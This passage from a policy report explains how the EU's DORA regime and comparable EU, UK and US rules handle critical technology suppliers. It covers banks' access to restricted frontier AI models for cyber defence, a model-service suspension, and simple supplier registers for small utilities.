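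One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. Under Article 35 it can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with a document request, investigation or inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion takes in €100 million a day, so it could pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

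The penalty doesn't apply when a supplier rejects a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to say it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't, and the overseer can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat is not very credible against a big cloud provider, because moving dozens of banks off it quickly could cause the disruption DORA is meant to prevent.

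### Early evidence on DORA

The first year's data show that shared suppliers matter. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to the ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Charles Russell Speechlys, citing the same report, says that third-party failures caused 29% of them and that 10% were cybersecurity incidents. Two thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions.

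The 29% figure overstates how often suppliers fail, because each affected firm files its own report. When one supplier serves fifty small banks, a single failure can count as fifty incidents. The figure still gives a fair idea of how often those failures affect firms. The category also includes failures at other financial firms and infrastructure providers. In February 2025 an outage of TARGET2, a payment system that the euro area's central banks run, stopped payments and securities settlement for several hours. In April a power cut in Spain and Portugal disrupted firms in every part of finance.

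The reports are better evidence that DORA exposes problems than that it prevents them. Most types of firm have no comparable data from an earlier year, and about 15% of the incidents notified in 2025 are missing because their final reports arrived too late. The ESAs also found that firms and countries still reported in different ways. But the registers have already proved useful, because the ESAs relied on them to compile the first list of critical suppliers.

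### European banks and the restricted models

In May 2026 Frank Elderson, a member of the European Central Bank's board, said that euro-area banks had no access to Mythos, but that this was "not an excuse for inaction" (Aaj News, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*, 2026). Later that month the ECB's outgoing vice-president, Luis de Guindos, said the banks were broadly not ready for the new models (CPO Magazine, *ECB Warning to Euro Banks*).

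The ESRB went further in its June warning and asked for measures to give the EU adequate and proportionate access to new frontier models. It objected to arrangements that favour certain kinds of institution or certain countries, because these would divide the single market. The concern is reasonable in finance, where a weak bank can endanger others that trade with it. But equal access would still leave small banks behind, as the ESRB recognised when it noted their fixed costs and limited access to specialists.

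On 7 July the ECB gave the largest euro-area banks until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. In its letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), it told them to speed up patching, improve detection and check how well their suppliers were prepared. It also postponed an annual questionnaire from September to February, which freed some staff for the work. The banks were still excluded from Mythos the next day, according to *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Canepa reported that the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England took a softer tone that week.

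The ECB also encouraged banks to exchange vulnerabilities and ways to fix them through groups they already trust. This advice is more specific than Article 45, whose examples are traces of attacks, attackers' methods, alerts and configuration tools. Such exchanges may be the quickest way for European banks to benefit from restricted models, because JPMorganChase and other Glasswing partners have been free to share findings since May.

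DORA gives the banks no right to the models. Under Article 26, some of the most important firms must let skilled testers attack their live systems at least every three years. But as ActuIA's *AI & Banks* argues, the law doesn't guarantee access to the tools an attacker might use. Anthropic's October access tiers may help more with access than DORA does, since they let European organisations apply directly.

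The ESAs say in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) that they have also asked relevant critical suppliers how they identify and manage the new risks. They expect to cover AI-related threats in their 2027 examinations. An examiner could usefully ask a cloud provider whether it has scanned its own systems with a restricted model, but DORA does not require the provider to tell its customers what it found.

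### How DORA would have handled the June suspension

A European bank that used Fable 5 for a critical function should have had Anthropic in its register and an alternative in its exit plan. If it had tested that plan, it could have switched to another model over the weekend. Neither the transition period in its contract nor an EU fine would have helped, because Anthropic could not keep serving foreign customers without breaking American law.

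Woodward and Rogoyski note that existing frameworks for supplier risk had not addressed cases where the law forces a supplier to withdraw its service and the supplier cannot fix the problem. DORA's exit plans are broad enough to cover this, if the bank thinks to include it. A better plan would name a fallback outside the same government's control and state how much worse the service would be. For a bank's night-time monitoring, a weaker downloaded model and an extra analyst might be enough for three weeks.

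DORA would be less useful in the invented example of the remote-access component, because its register lists contracts, not the software inside each product. If a hospital kept such a register, it would show the scanner's maker but probably not the flawed component. The hospital would also need a list of components from the maker. The Cyber Resilience Act will require such lists for many products, but not for medical devices.

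### Other sectors in Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU's NIS2 directive places some requirements similar to DORA's on organisations in 18 sectors, including hospitals and utilities. Member states implement it through national laws, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them for missing the October 2024 deadline.

| Rules | Whom they cover | What they require about suppliers | Direct oversight of suppliers |
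|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial firms | Register, concentration assessment, exit plans | Yes, for designated suppliers |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Manage the security risks of direct suppliers | Only of suppliers in sectors it covers, such as cloud services |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to finance | Suppliers must test and report on their own resilience | Yes, after designation |
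| US Bank Service Company Act | Banks and companies that do certain work for them | Banks must notify regulators of such services | Yes, regulators can examine the services |
| US grid standard CIP-013 | Owners and operators of larger grid systems | A plan for supply-chain risks in purchasing | No |

NIS2 requires a hospital to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, but it does not require the hospital to keep a DORA-style register, assess its reliance on a few suppliers or write an exit plan for each critical service. EU bodies may jointly study the risks of particular supply chains, so they could examine a widely used pump controller or AI model. NIS2 also allows organisations to share information voluntarily, including about vulnerabilities. If a covered organisation asks, national response teams must scan its systems for flaws, which could help a hospital with few security staff.

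The smallest operators mostly fall outside NIS2, which generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and total assets above €10 million. Governments can include smaller ones in special cases, such as a country's only provider of an essential service. A town waterworks with six employees would usually have no duties under the directive and no right to ask for the scan.

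British rules come closest to requiring suppliers to share. A supplier that the Treasury designates as critical to finance must give its customers enough timely information to manage the risks of using its services. That could include a serious flaw in its own service, but not one it finds in somebody else's product. British authorities have also asked firms to strengthen their oversight of suppliers, according to the Digital Watch summary *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance*. For other sectors, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let regulators designate critical suppliers to organisations such as hospitals and water companies.

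American rules are more fragmented. A company that serves banks must tell them as soon as possible about an incident that disrupts its service for four hours or more. The grid standard requires a power company's purchasing plan to address how vendors will disclose known flaws in their products. This is close to the disclosure operators need when AI finds flaws, but the standard binds power companies rather than their vendors, and it leaves out many small local utilities. Federal law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their cyber risks every five years, but it doesn't require them to keep a register of suppliers.

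Copying all of DORA for small utilities would be a mistake, because a superintendent with one colleague would have to put off repairs to do the register and exit plans that a bank can assign to a department. But a state agency or rural water association could keep a much simpler register for them, listing only which controllers and remote-access tools each utility uses, who maintains them, and whom to phone in an emergency.

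In July, such a register could have helped Minnesota identify the towns that used the exposed controllers and phone them as soon as CISA updated its warning. The list would also be valuable to an attacker, so the agency would have to guard it and give callers only the entries they need.

A register still wouldn't make a supplier reveal a flaw or keep a model running. Governments and donors that pay for utilities' protection could use their contracts to ask monitoring firms to pass on findings that affect their customers' equipment, and to keep a second model ready in case they lose the first. The firms would probably charge more, but they could spread the cost over hundreds of utilities that could never negotiate such terms alone.
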